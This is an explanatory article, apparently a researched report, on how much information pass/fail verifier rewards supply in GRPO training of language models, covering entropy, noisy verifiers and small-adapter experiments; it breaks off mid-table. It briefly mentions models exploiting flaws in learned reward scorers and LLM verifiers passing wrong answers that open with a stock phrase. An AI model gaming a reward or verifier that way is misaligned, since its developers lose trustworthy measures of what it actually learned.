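# How much a pass/fail reward can teach, and why medium-difficulty prompts give the most training signal

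## Pass/fail training and the measure of information

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts each problem several times, the program marks each attempt right or wrong, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the right ones more likely and attempts like the wrong ones less likely. Developers apply the method mostly to mathematics and programming, where comparing a final answer or running a set of tests can replace a human judge. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reported that this kind of training raised a model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%, although the developers gave the model no worked solutions to imitate at that stage.

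A model may write thousands of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) and receive only a single 1 or 0 as feedback. That reward carries at most one bit of information, and far less when the model nearly always passes or nearly always fails the problem. Many training recipes therefore favour problems that the model solves some of the time.

### One training step on one problem

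Much of this work uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. In that first version, a separate learned model scored the attempts. The *DeepSeek-R1* developers used fixed rules for reasoning problems instead, because they had found that a model in large-scale training tends to exploit a learned scorer's flaws.

A problem in *DeepSeek-R1* can illustrate a GRPO step: for a > 1, find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x. The correct answer is (√(4a − 3) − 1)/2.

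1. *Sample a group.* The model, which this literature calls the policy, writes G complete attempts at the prompt. Each attempt, from first token to final answer, is a rollout, and the G rollouts form a group. The model picks each token at random according to its own probabilities, so the rollouts differ. Let G be 8.

2. *Verify each rollout.* The verifier, an automatic checker, compares each final answer with the reference answer. Suppose that two rollouts pass and six fail. One of the six may have squared the equation twice and added up all four roots of the resulting quartic, three of them spurious, which gives 0. The verifier ignores the reasoning, so a rollout with one slip in its last line gets the same reward of 0 as a rollout of nonsense. The two passes get a reward of 1.

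3. *Subtract the baseline.* The mean reward of the group is 2/8 = 0.25. Subtracting it leaves +0.75 for each pass and −0.25 for each failure.

4. *Divide by the standard deviation.* For these eight rewards the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Division gives +1.73 for each pass and −0.58 for each failure. These numbers are the advantages.

5. *Update the model.* GRPO attaches a rollout's advantage to every token in it. The optimizer then changes the model's parameters to make the tokens of the two passing rollouts more probable and those of the six failing rollouts less probable, in proportion to the advantages.

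In symbols, with R_i for the reward of rollout i, the advantage is

A_i = (R_i − mean(R_1, …, R_G)) / std(R_1, …, R_G).

When k of the G rewards are 1 and the rest are 0, the advantage can take only two values. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025) gives them as √((1 − k/G)/(k/G)) for a pass and −√((k/G)/(1 − k/G)) for a failure. With k = 2 and G = 8, they are √3 and −1/√3, matching the figures above. The advantages in a group always sum to zero. Here the two passes contribute +3.46 in total and the six failures −3.46. If all eight rollouts had passed or all had failed, every difference in the third step would have been zero and the problem would have contributed nothing to the update.

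The full algorithm adds two safeguards to the update, neither of which affects how the advantages are calculated. A clipping rule removes the incentive to push a probability further once it has moved outside a set range around its value at the time of sampling. A penalty term discourages the model from drifting far from a reference copy of itself.

In practice, each training step covers many problems. *DeepSeek-R1* sampled 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions, or 512 rollouts per step, for 10,400 steps. It also added a second reward, equal in weight to the first, for putting the reasoning and the answer inside the required tags, so the total reward in that run was not strictly pass/fail. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 rollouts per question. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) reports that practitioners usually choose 8 or 16 by convention rather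 than by calculation.

### The policy gradient and the baseline

The steps above look like a recipe, but most of it follows from one formula. Let p be the pass rate of a prompt x, the probability that a rollout from the current model passes. If π(y | x) is the probability that the model writes rollout y, and R(y) is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, then p is the sum of π(y | x) R(y) over all possible rollouts. Training should move the parameters in the direction that raises p fastest, which is the gradient ∇p. Nobody can sum over every possible rollout. However, the identity ∇π = π ∇log π turns the sum into an average, and sampling can estimate an average:

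∇p = E[ R(y) ∇log π(y | x) ].

This is the policy gradient. The factor ∇log π(y | x) is the score of the rollout, the direction in parameter space that makes that rollout more likely. We can estimate the gradient by sampling rollouts, weighting each one's score by its reward, and averaging the results.

REINFORCE, the oldest algorithm of this family, does exactly that. With rewards of 0 and 1 it has an obvious weakness, which Thrampoulidis and his co-authors point out: a failure has weight zero, so the estimate ignores the failing rollouts altogether, and it varies a great deal from one sample to the next. The remedy is to subtract a baseline b from the reward:

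∇p = E[ (R(y) − b) ∇log π(y | x) ].

The formula is exact for any baseline b that does not depend on the rollout. The probabilities of all rollouts sum to 1 whatever the parameters are, so the average score is zero, and subtracting b from the reward does not change the average of the estimate. A well-chosen baseline reduces the estimate's variance. It also gives failures a negative weight, so they contribute too. The reward minus the baseline is the simplest form of the advantage.

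Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm GRPO is based on, gets its baseline from a value model, a separate network that learns to predict the reward and is typically about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* replaced this network with the group's mean reward, which saves memory and computation.

The group mean includes the rollout's own reward, so this baseline depends on the rollout. Averaging only the other seven rewards removes that dependence. In the worked group, it would give each pass 1 − 1/7 ≈ 0.857 and each failure −2/7 ≈ −0.286. Bay and Yearick prove that the group-mean values are exactly (G − 1)/G times these for every rollout. Here the factor is 7/8, which gives 0.75 and −0.25. A constant factor only rescales the step, and the learning rate (the setting that fixes the size of every update) can absorb it. Dividing by the standard deviation matters more, because the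 standard deviation varies from problem to problem. Thrampoulidis and colleagues note that this division makes the result a biased estimate of ∇p.

### The cost of rollouts

Sampling the group is usually the slowest part of the step. Iso, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding*, timed GRPO on models with eight billion parameters. For a model that already reasoned at length, a step took 185.3 seconds on average, including 133.6 for generation and 31.4 for the training computation itself. For a base model with no such preparation, generation took 100.0 of 151.2 seconds. *NgramRL* (2026) explains that generation is slow because the model must produce a rollout one token at a time. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that a single round of rollouts typically lasts 15 to 20 minutes with a model of 32 billion parameters.

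The share of step time spent on generation varies. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, collected earlier measurements ranging from roughly 70% to over 90% for long outputs. In their own tests they found 49%, rising to 58% when the model wrote longer chains of reasoning, and they attribute the lower figures to the shorter responses in their data. Some systems generate and update at the same time, which hides part of the delay, but generation still needs the hardware. In one such system, Iso and colleagues set aside 12 of 16 machines for generation alone.

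Pass/fail training yields little feedback for the computation it uses. Early in the *DeepSeek-R1* run, a rollout could be up to 32,768 tokens long, so a step of 512 rollouts could use almost 17 million tokens and yield 512 judgements of correctness. Engineers can reduce the computation each rollout takes, and they can also choose prompts so that more of the rollouts contribute to learning. Gholipour and colleagues treat these as separate approaches, since generating a rollout faster does not make it useful. Choosing prompts this way requires some measure of how much a pass/fail judgement can teach.

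### Surprise, entropy and mutual information

Information theory supplies one such measure. It starts from the surprise of a single outcome, which is −log2 q bits for an outcome with probability q. A fair coin that lands heads gives 1 bit. For a bent coin that lands heads a quarter of the time, heads gives 2 bits and tails gives 0.415. An outcome that was certain gives 0. The logarithm makes the surprises of independent events add, so two heads in a row from the fair coin, with probability 1/4, give 2 bits.

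Entropy is the average surprise, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

H = −Σ q log2 q.

The bent coin has an entropy of 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 0.415 ≈ 0.811 bits per toss, and the fair coin has 1 bit. Heads from the bent coin is more surprising than either result from the fair coin, but it comes up too rarely to make up for the predictable tails.

Entropy measures how uncertain an observation is, which is not yet how much the observation reveals about something else. That second quantity is mutual information, the average drop in uncertainty about X after one observes Y:

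I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y),

where H(X | Y) is the entropy that remains in X, on average, once Y is known. Suppose a box holds a fair coin and a coin with two heads. Someone draws one at random, tosses it once and announces the result. Before the toss, the identity of the coin is worth 1 bit of uncertainty. Tails, which comes up a quarter of the time, settles the question. Heads leaves odds of two to one in favour of the two-headed coin, and so 0.918 bits of uncertainty. The average remainder is 0.75 × 0.918 ≈ 0.689 bits, and the toss has therefore yielded 0.311 bits about the coin.

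Starting from the entropy of the toss gives the same number. The toss lands heads three times in four, so its entropy is 0.811 bits. Half a bit of that comes from chance in tossing the fair coin, which leaves 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits. An observation can never reveal more about anything than its own entropy, and it often reveals less.

A verifier's verdict is like the toss. It is useful in training only for what it indicates about how to change the parameters. The relevant quantity is therefore the mutual information between the verdict and whatever is unknown about that change.

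### Three prompts, and two questions about them

Suppose a model passes prompt A 2% of the time, prompt B 50% of the time and prompt C 90% of the time. The trainer samples each prompt 8 times per step.

| Prompt | Pass rate | Average passes in 8 rollouts | Surprise of a pass | Surprise of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 0.16 | 5.64 bits | 0.03 bits |
| B | 50% | 4 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| C | 90% | 7.2 | 0.15 bits | 3.32 bits |

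A pass on prompt A is surprising, and GRPO gives it a large weight. In a group with one pass and seven failures, the pass gets an advantage of +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. Prompt C often produces the reverse, with −2.65 for the one failure and +0.38 for each of the seven passes. An even split on B gives +1 for each pass and −1 for each failure. The rarer outcome in a group has both the larger surprise and the advantage of larger magnitude, but information and training signal are different quantities.

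The information in a verdict and the size of the update built on it are different quantities. If the verifier gave a reward of 10 for a pass instead of 1, the verdict would carry the same information, but the rewards minus their mean would grow tenfold, and so would the update. Dividing by the standard deviation would cancel this change, which is one practical reason to do it. The update can also differ between two prompts that both have a 50% pass rate, even though their verdicts have equal entropy. If one prompt's passing and failing rollouts have nearly the same average score, its update will be far shorter because the pushes in the two directions almost cancel.

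So there are two separate questions about A, B and C. The first is how many bits the verdict can carry about what the model should do differently. This depends on the probabilities of passing and failing, and on how the verdict relates to what is unknown. The second is how large an update eight rollouts produce, and how closely it would match the update from another eight rollouts of the same model on the same prompt. The answer depends on the scores, the group size and the rule that turns rewards into advantages.

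## How many bits a pass/fail reward can carry

A verdict behaves like a toss of a bent coin that comes up "pass" with probability p and "fail" with probability 1 − p. Its average surprise, the binary entropy, is

H(p) = −p log2 p − (1 − p) log2(1 − p).

The model passes prompt A 2% of the time, which gives an average of 0.02 × 5.64 + 0.98 × 0.03 ≈ 0.14 bits per verdict. Prompt B, with a 50% pass rate, gives 1 bit. Prompt C, with a 90% pass rate, gives 0.47 bits. A prompt with a 10% pass rate gives the same amount, because swapping the labels "pass" and "fail" doesn't change the entropy.

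A pass/fail reward can carry the most bits when the pass rate p is 50%. The slope of the curve is log2((1 − p)/p), which is positive below p = 0.5, zero at 0.5 and negative above it. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives this derivation as one of several reasons for steering groups of rollouts towards a 50% pass rate.

| Pass rate | Entropy of one verdict | Fewest verdicts per bit, on average |
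|---|---|---|
| 0.1% or 99.9% | 0.011 bits | 88 |
| 1% or 99% | 0.081 bits | 12.4 |
| 2% (prompt A) or 98% | 0.141 bits | 7.1 |
| 5% or 95% | 0.286 bits | 3.5 |
| 10% or 90% (prompt C) | 0.469 bits | 2.1 |
| 25% or 75% | 0.811 bits | 1.2 |
| 40% or 60% | 0.971 bits | 1.03 |
| 50% (prompt B) | 1 bit | 1 |

The top of the curve is nearly flat. The entropy stays above 0.9 bits for pass rates between about 32% and 68%, and it drops to half a bit only at 11% and 89%. It falls quickly towards the ends, where lowering the pass rate from 1% to 0.1% cuts the entropy by a factor of seven.

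### The worth of a rare success

Rishabh Agarwal, a reinforcement learning researcher, objected to the one-bit limit in an online debate because success on a hard problem seems to carry much more information than that. He argued that a reward for a solution the model finds one time in a million should change the weights more than a reward for one it finds one time in ten.

He is right about the single event. A one-in-a-million pass has a surprise of 19.9 bits, and a one-in-ten pass has 3.3. On prompt A, a pass carries 5.64 bits. If a learner has a long list of equally likely marking rules, and a rollout would pass according to 2% of them, then a pass eliminates the other 98%. That leaves a fiftieth of the list, and log2 50 = 5.64. A failure eliminates only 2% of the list, which gives 0.03 bits.

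But we can't get passes on demand. In 100 rollouts on prompt A, the two expected passes supply about 11.3 bits and the 98 failures supply about 2.9, for a total of roughly 14 bits. The same number of rollouts on prompt B supplies 100 bits. For the one-in-a-million solution, the average is 0.00002 bits per rollout, or one bit for every 47,000 rollouts. The one-bit limit applies to the average per rollout, so a single success can still carry 20 bits.

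If a teacher gives the model a passing rollout for prompt A, the model receives 5.64 bits at once. A model that has to find one by sampling needs 50 attempts on average, which yield about 7.1 bits in total, or 0.14 per attempt.

### From the verdict to the update

The optimizer works with an update, a vector with one component for each model parameter. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), an article by John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, gives a short proof that this vector holds no more information about the reward than the advantage does, even though its several billion components could in principle hold far more than one bit.

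The proof treats a rollout and its reward as a message about an unknown reward function F, the verifier's rule for what passes. The proof concerns how much information the update U carries about F, given the history (the current parameters and all the training that led to them). For a single rollout, U = S × Adv, where S is the rollout's score and Adv is its advantage.

1. *The score reveals nothing new about F.* The model writes the rollout from its own probabilities before the verifier runs. Anyone with the parameters and the rollout can compute S without knowing what the verifier accepts. Therefore I(S; F | history) = 0.

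2. *Multiplying the score by the advantage adds nothing.* According to the data processing inequality, no calculation on an observation can increase what the observation reveals about something else. U is a calculation on S and Adv, so I(U; F | history) ≤ I((S, Adv); F | history).

3. *Only the advantage remains.* The information in a pair is the information in one member plus whatever the other adds. The score contributes zero, which leaves I(Adv; F | S, history).

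4. *Entropy sets the ceiling.* No observation can reveal more than its own entropy, so this last quantity is at most H(Adv).

If the baseline is a fixed number, the advantage of a pass/fail rollout has two possible values, and H(Adv) equals H(p). Suppose the baseline is 0.25. Before the verifier runs, an engineer with the rollout could compute both candidate updates, 0.75 × S for a pass and −0.25 × S for a failure. The verdict only determines which one is applied. The update's billions of components come from the rollout, which the model can produce without a verifier.

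The current parameters already carry information about F because earlier verdicts shaped them, so the proof conditions on the history to count only what the new rollout adds. These additions sum over a whole run. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the model that *DeepSeek-R1* trained without worked solutions, received about 5.3 million judgements of correctness, which can hold at most 5.3 million bits, or two-thirds of a megabyte. Thinking Machines cites totals like this to explain why training a very small set of added weights matched full training in its experiments. It estimates that ordinary text supplies around 1 bit per token in supervised training, so reinforcement learning with rollouts of several thousand tokens takes in about a thousandth as much information per token.

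Thinking Machines acknowledge that the proof covers only policy-gradient methods. An algorithm that also trained the model to predict its environment, such as the output of a program it runs, could get more information from the same rollout.

### What the bits are about

The verdicts narrow down F, the rule that decides what passes. For a mathematics problem with one reference answer, the candidates for F are the possible reference answers. In the worked example, √(a − √(a + x)) = x, a failure for the answer 0 removes 0 from the candidates but does not show that the mistake was keeping three spurious roots. *STRIDE* (2026), which proposes written feedback on individual reasoning steps, applies the same inequality with the correct steps in place of F. It observes that rollouts with different errors can receive the same reward, so the gradient cannot show where or why the reasoning failed.

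F may also differ from what the developers wanted. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) considers a designer who sends an agent k bits about the intended reward function, from which the agent constructs a proxy. The proxy cannot contain more than k bits about the intended function. Similarly, verdicts depend on the developers' intention only through the verifier, so they cannot carry more information about it than the verifier does. If a test suite never tries an empty input, no number of verdicts will reveal how the developers want a program to handle one.

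A mathematics question already determines its answer, so a reasoner with unlimited time could predict every verdict and would learn nothing from any of them. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) writes this as H(Y | X) = 0 for a question X with answer Y, and argues that what matters is how much of the answer a model can extract with the computation it has. The entropies in the table above likewise assume a learner that cannot work out the verdict for itself.

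A reward that carries few bits can still be very useful. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post, accepts a figure of about one bit per rollout but argues that this bit bears directly on whether the task succeeded, while most of the bits in ordinary text concern incidental details. The post's author calls the idea speculative. But the underlying point is sound, because mutual information measures how much a message narrows down the possibilities, without measuring how useful that is. One bit is enough to choose between a model that solves every problem and a model that solves none. In *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit*, Lu, Van Roy and colleagues (2023) therefore ask which information an agent should seek, as well as how to get it.

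### Verdicts that carry less than H(p)

H(p) is the entropy of the verdict for someone who knows the pass rate but has not read the rollout. The update also depends on the rollout, and a reader can often predict the verdict from the rollout's text. For example, if a model reaches its length limit before it states an answer, the reward of 0 is predictable and adds little or no information.

Suppose a prompt has a pass rate of 50%, but 40% of its rollouts hit the length limit and fail. The other 60% must then pass five times in six, so each of their verdicts has an entropy of 0.65 bits. Once a rollout is known to have hit the limit, its verdict adds no information, so the average is 0.6 × 0.65 = 0.39 bits per rollout, compared with the 1 bit calculated from the pass rate alone. The training recipe of Zhu and colleagues excludes from the update any rollout that hit a limit on length, time or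 number of steps.

A reward can have an entropy of 1 bit and still carry no information about correctness. Mao and colleagues replaced the verifier with a random draw, independent of the rollout's content, and proved that the mutual information between such a reward and the rollout's correctness is zero, whatever the odds of the draw. Some models improved anyway. One intermediate version of OLMo-2, an open model with seven billion parameters, gained an average of 26.8 percentage points on synthetic arithmetic over eight runs, starting from 13.5%. The results were erratic: four of the eight runs produced most of the gain, and across twelve versions from the same stage of training, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points. None of the gain can have come from rewards that identified right answers, so a rise in accuracy is a poor measure of how many bits the rewards supplied.

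### Several rollouts on one prompt

A group yields G verdicts. Zhu and colleagues put the joint entropy of the verdicts at G × H(p), because the entropies of independent observations add. If the verdicts depend on one another, their joint entropy is lower, so G × H(p) is still an upper limit.

When a problem has a single reference answer, the verdicts depend on one another, because rollouts that end in the same answer get the same verdict. Suppose the rollouts in a group contain m distinct final answers, counting equivalent forms such as 1/2 and 0.5 as one. Either one of these is the reference answer and only the rollouts that gave it pass, or none of them is and every rollout fails. That makes m + 1 possible patterns of verdicts, so the entropy is at most log2(m + 1) bits, which it reaches only if all the patterns are equally likely.

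Two groups of eight rollouts from the training runs of Zhu and colleagues show how much difference this makes. One problem asks for the surface area of a 3 × 3 × 3 cube with a 1 × 1 tunnel drilled through the centre of each pair of opposite faces. Six rollouts answered 84 and two gave the correct answer, 72. At this 25% pass rate, G × H(p) is 6.5 bits, but two distinct answers allow only three patterns, which lowers the limit to log2 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. The other problem asks how many of 50 students can score above the class mean. Seven rollouts gave the correct answer, 49, and one gave 25, having assumed that at most half of a class can score above the mean. Here G × H(p) is 4.3 bits, and the limit from distinct answers is again 1.58 bits.

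Zhu and colleagues then restarted both problems from part of an earlier rollout, to bring the pass rates closer to 50%. The students problem, restarted from the opening part of the failed rollout, produced four answers of 49 and four of 25. This raised G × H(p) from 4.3 to 8 bits, but with only two answers, the verdicts could still provide at most 1.58 bits about which was right. The cube problem, restarted from the opening part of a successful rollout, produced four answers of 72, three of 78 and one of 84. The third answer raised the limit to 2 bits. New candidates can matter more for learning the reference answer than an even split between passes and failures.

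The number of distinct answers is known only after sampling. Before sampling, the limit is a looser log2(G + 1) bits, because G rollouts contain at most G distinct answers. This is 3.17 bits for a group of 8 and 4.09 bits for a group of 16. Neither limit applies to tasks with many acceptable solutions. For example, eight different programs may pass or fail a set of tests in any of 256 combinations, so the limit for such tasks is G × H(p).

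With one reference answer, both G × H(p) and log2(G + 1) hold, and the smaller decides. For groups of eight:

| Prompt | Many acceptable solutions | One reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| A (2%) | 1.13 bits | 1.13 bits |
| B (50%) | 8 bits | 3.17 bits |
| C (90%) | 3.75 bits | 3.17 bits |

The missing bits on prompt B resemble the half bit that came from tossing the fair coin in the box. Someone who already knew the reference answer would still be unsure which of the eight rollouts would pass, because part of the entropy comes from the model's random sampling. Finding out which ones passed would tell them nothing more about the answer.

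This shrinks some of the totals in Thinking Machines' article. They trained on about 10,000 competition problems from MATH, with 32 rollouts each, and allowed one bit per rollout, or 320,000 bits in total. If each problem has a single reference answer, 32 rollouts can reveal at most log2 33 ≈ 5.04 bits about it, so the limit is about 50,000 bits. The smaller total strengthens their conclusion that the rewards contain little information compared with the size of the model.

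GRPO can lose some of the information in the verdicts. When all eight rollouts give the same answer, the verdicts show whether that answer is right, which is worth up to 1 bit. But the group's advantages are all zero whether the eight pass or fail, so the update carries none of that information.

### Verifiers that make mistakes

So far the verifier has been perfect. Real ones err in both directions. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, model the verifier as a noisy channel that sometimes flips the correct verdict. A wrong answer receives a pass with probability ρ0, the false-positive rate. A right answer receives a failure with probability ρ1, the false-negative rate. If the model answers correctly with probability p, the recorded pass rate is

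q = (1 − ρ1)p + ρ0(1 − p),

and the information that a recorded verdict carries about correctness is

I = H(q) − p H(ρ1) − (1 − p) H(ρ0).

The two subtracted terms measure the verifier's randomness, which is the uncertainty about the reward that remains once we know whether the answer was right.

If both error rates are 10%, then q = 0.1 + 0.8p, and the subtracted terms add up to H(0.1) = 0.469 bits for every prompt.

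| Prompt | True pass rate | Recorded pass rate | Entropy of recorded verdict | Information about correctness | Information with a perfect verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 11.6% | 0.52 bits | 0.05 bits | 0.14 bits |
| B | 50% | 50% | 1 bit | 0.53 bits | 1 bit |
| C | 90% | 82% | 0.68 bits | 0.21 bits | 0.47 bits |

Prompt B keeps about half of its information and prompt A about a third. In 1,000 rollouts on A, 20 are correct, and the verifier passes 18 of them. It also passes 98 of the 980 wrong ones. Only 18 of the 116 recorded passes, about 16%, are correct answers, and GRPO cannot distinguish them from the rest. The verifier's errors also raise the entropy of the recorded verdict from 0.14 to 0.52 bits, so an engineer who chose prompts by their recorded pass rates would conclude that A had become more informative when it had become less informative.

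On hard prompts, false positives remove more information than false negatives do. With a 10% false positive rate and no false negatives, prompt A's verdicts carry 0.06 bits, compared with 0.12 bits when the two rates are swapped. On prompt C, false negatives remove more information, leaving 0.28 bits when they are the only errors, compared with 0.39 bits for false positives alone.

Errors on this scale do occur. Cai and colleagues cite an analysis of a mathematics dataset in which over 38% of the answers that a rule-based checker marked wrong were right. This differs from the false-negative rate, which is the share of right answers that the checker marked wrong. That rate would be about 28% if the checker had failed half of all answers and never passed a wrong one. Language models used as verifiers can also pass wrong answers. Cai and colleagues cite false-positive rates of 35% to 66.8% for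 answers that merely open with a stock phrase about solving the problem step by step.

A model can still learn despite the lost information. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) summarise a verifier by J, the probability that it passes a right answer minus the probability that it passes a wrong one. With 10% errors in both directions, J is 0.8. In their simplified mathematical model of GRPO, errors slow training but leave the final accuracy unchanged as long as J is positive. At J = 0, the verdicts are independent of correctness and the model stops improving. When J is negative, the model's accuracy falls. They found the same boundary when they trained a three-billion-parameter model on Python problems and added artificial errors to the rewards.

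Mutual information does not reflect that reversal. A verifier that is wrong 90% of the time carries as much information as one that is right 90% of the time, because anyone who knew about the fault could flip every verdict, but GRPO does not flip them. The average push and the amount of information also shrink at different rates. With 40% errors in both directions, J is 0.2, and on prompt B the average advantage of right answers over wrong ones is a fifth of its error-free value. The information falls much further, from 1 bit to 0.03 bits.

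By the data processing inequality, no formula applied to the recorded rewards can recover the lost bits. One correction in Cai and colleagues' work replaces a recorded reward r with (r − ρ0)/(1 − ρ0 − ρ1). When both error rates, ρ0 and ρ1, are 10%, this turns a 1 into 1.125 and a 0 into −0.125. The corrected reward is right on average, but it still takes only two values, and each rollout's verdict still has a one-in-ten chance of being wrong. Adding information requires a new observation, which Cai and colleagues get by also sending a random sample of the rejected answers to a second verifier, a small language model. They use its judgements to estimate how often the first verifier rejects right answers.

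In their channel, errors occur at random, regardless of what the rollout contains. But a checker that cannot recognise 12/36 as 1/3 will reject it every time. More rollouts average out random errors but not a consistent one like this. In information terms, the checker has no noise, so its verdicts carry their full entropy about F, even though F is the wrong rule.

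## Tests of the one-bit limit and what it leaves out

Experiments can't refute the one-bit limit, which is a mathematical result, but they can test a prediction based on it. If a whole training run supplies few bits about what passes, a small set of trainable parameters should be enough to store everything the model learns from the verdicts.

### Rank-1 adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a model's weights and trains a small addition to them, called the adapter. It replaces each weight matrix W with W + γBA, where γ is a constant, B is a tall, thin matrix and A is a short, wide one. The number of columns in B is the adapter's rank. A 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix has 16.8 million entries, while a rank-1 adapter for it has 8,192.

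Thinking Machines compared adapters with full fine-tuning, which trains every weight. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, on GSM8K, a set of primary-school mathematics problems, and on the harder MATH set. They avoided Qwen models for this test because Qwen's developers had added data to improve mathematics during pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, which makes it harder to tell what reinforcement learning adds. With the learning rate tuned separately for each setting, rank-1 adapters reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning, within the noise of the runs.

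At one bit per rollout, the MATH run could supply at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for this model has about 3 million parameters, and Thinking Machines cite an estimate that networks can store 2 bits per parameter. The adapter would then have room for about 6 million bits, about 19 times what the run could supply. They then trained Qwen3-8B on DeepMath, a larger set of mostly harder problems. The learning curves were again almost identical for all ranks and for full fine-tuning, as were the results on held-out AIME problems.

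### Thirteen parameters

A rank-1 adapter is still much larger than the count of bits requires. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much smaller. The authors, from Meta's research group FAIR, Cornell and Carnegie Mellon, introduced an adapter called TinyLoRA:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ.

The matrices U, Σ and V come from a standard factorisation of the frozen weights W and keep only the two strongest directions of W. Each P is a small, fixed random matrix that recombines those directions. Training adjusts only the coefficients v₁ to vᵤ. Many weight matrices can share the same coefficients, so the whole model can have as few as one trainable parameter.

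Training a 13-parameter adapter with GRPO raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K from 76% to 91%. With 120 parameters, accuracy reached 95%. At 16 bits each, the 13 parameters can hold 208 bits. The run used 7,500 problems, four rollouts per problem and three passes through the data, so its 90,000 pass/fail rewards could have supplied up to 90,000 bits, more than 400 times what the adapter could hold. The one-bit limit therefore can't explain why 208 bits were enough. The model must already have been close to solving these problems.

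Some of the gain may also have come from learning to answer in the expected form. In the paper's second set of experiments, which used a different training recipe, the same model scored 88.2% on GSM8K before training and 91.8% after training 13 parameters. Gains were larger on harder problems. Across six mathematics benchmarks, the average rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 parameters and 53.2% with 196, compared with 55.2% for full fine-tuning.

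The results also depend heavily on the model. Morris and colleagues found that Llama barely improved with fewer than five parameters, and that Qwen models generally needed about a tenth as many parameters as Llama for the same performance. *How Low Can You Go* (Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues, 2026) tested TinyLoRA on ten models. With four parameters, GRPO improved the base version of Qwen2.5-7B by 6.9 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of 500 test problems. Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek models of similar size gained at most 1.9 points with four parameters or fewer. Even Qwen improved much more with larger adapters, gaining 16.9 points with 256 parameters and 28.5 with a LoRA adapter of 81 million.

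### What small adapters prove

The success of small adapters is consistent with the one-bit limit but doesn't prove it, because small adapters can also succeed in supervised training, where the model learns to reproduce a given text. Thinking Machines found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized supervised datasets, even though it estimates that text supplies about one bit per token. A small adapter is enough whenever the model needs only a small change, however much information the training data contain.

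One contrast in the same experiments supports the limit. In supervised training, low- and medium-rank adapters fell behind after a number of steps that depended on their rank, as if they had run out of capacity, while in reinforcement learning even rank-1 adapters kept up.

*Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, a 2026 Stanford student project by Gernitis, tested the link between bits and adapter size more directly. If information determines the size needed, a reward on every token should require a higher rank than a single verdict, but rank 1 did about as well as full fine-tuning with both. With one verdict per rollout, rank 1 reached 55.0% on held-out MATH problems and full fine-tuning reached 55.3%. With a reward on every token from a larger model, the figures were 42.7% and 42.0%. However, each run had only 1,600 rollouts of at most 1,536 tokens, so a rank-1 adapter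 may have had enough capacity even for the denser reward. The project also used a single model with 1.7 billion parameters and tested it on only 100 problems.

Two smaller replications deserve little weight. The documentation for TRL, Hugging Face's training library, reports that a rank-1 adapter matched full fine-tuning over 500 steps on a model with three billion parameters. But it compares only rewards during training, so it does not show whether the two models did equally well on new problems. The other, a blog post titled *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, trained a small network to memorise one value out of N. The network needed two attempts when it was shown the value, but with only right-or-wrong feedback it needed 19 attempts for N = 10, 129 for N = 100 and 599 for N = 500. Blind guessing would take about N attempts, so this confirms little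 more than that guessing is slow. The post's test with language models failed because only 3 of 120 runs converged.

Other researchers found that low-rank adapters can do worse. *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (2025) compared over 12 kinds of adapter and reported that rank-1 adapters severely limited what the models could learn. In *Plasticity vs. Rigidity* (2026), which gave each model 24 hours of training, two models with 1.5 billion parameters earned more reward at rank 256 than at lower ranks, while two other small models became unstable at high ranks. But when *Structure Over Scale* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on hard DeepMath problems with a batch size of 256, a rank-8 adapter finished at 20.3% accuracy on the training problems and a rank-256 adapter finished at 3.5%, with one run of each. Too little capacity can't explain why the larger adapter did worse. Some adapters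 are harder to train, so a failed rank-1 run does not show that the verdicts carried more information than the adapter could hold.

Finding a solution can also take a larger adapter than storing it. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a four-billion-parameter model through a rank-64 adapter, then taught a TinyLoRA version to imitate it token by token. They stored the small adapter's 3,984 parameters at 2.3 bits each, or about 9,000 bits. The small adapter kept 84% to 97% of the larger one's accuracy in four subjects, including mathematics and programming. In mathematics, imitation gave the small adapter about 10% more reward than reinforcement learning did in the same number of steps. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) also reduced the weight changes to rank 1 after training and kept most of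 the accuracy on MATH.

### Showing the answer and marking a guess

Suppose the answer to a question is a single token, and the model gives the right one with probability p. Supervised training shows the model the right answer, which provides −log2 p bits of information. Reinforcement learning shows only whether the model's guess was right, which provides H(p) bits on average.

| Probability of the right answer | Surprise when shown the answer | Average information from marking a guess |
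|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 16.6 bits | 0.0002 bits |
| 0.1% | 10.0 bits | 0.011 bits |
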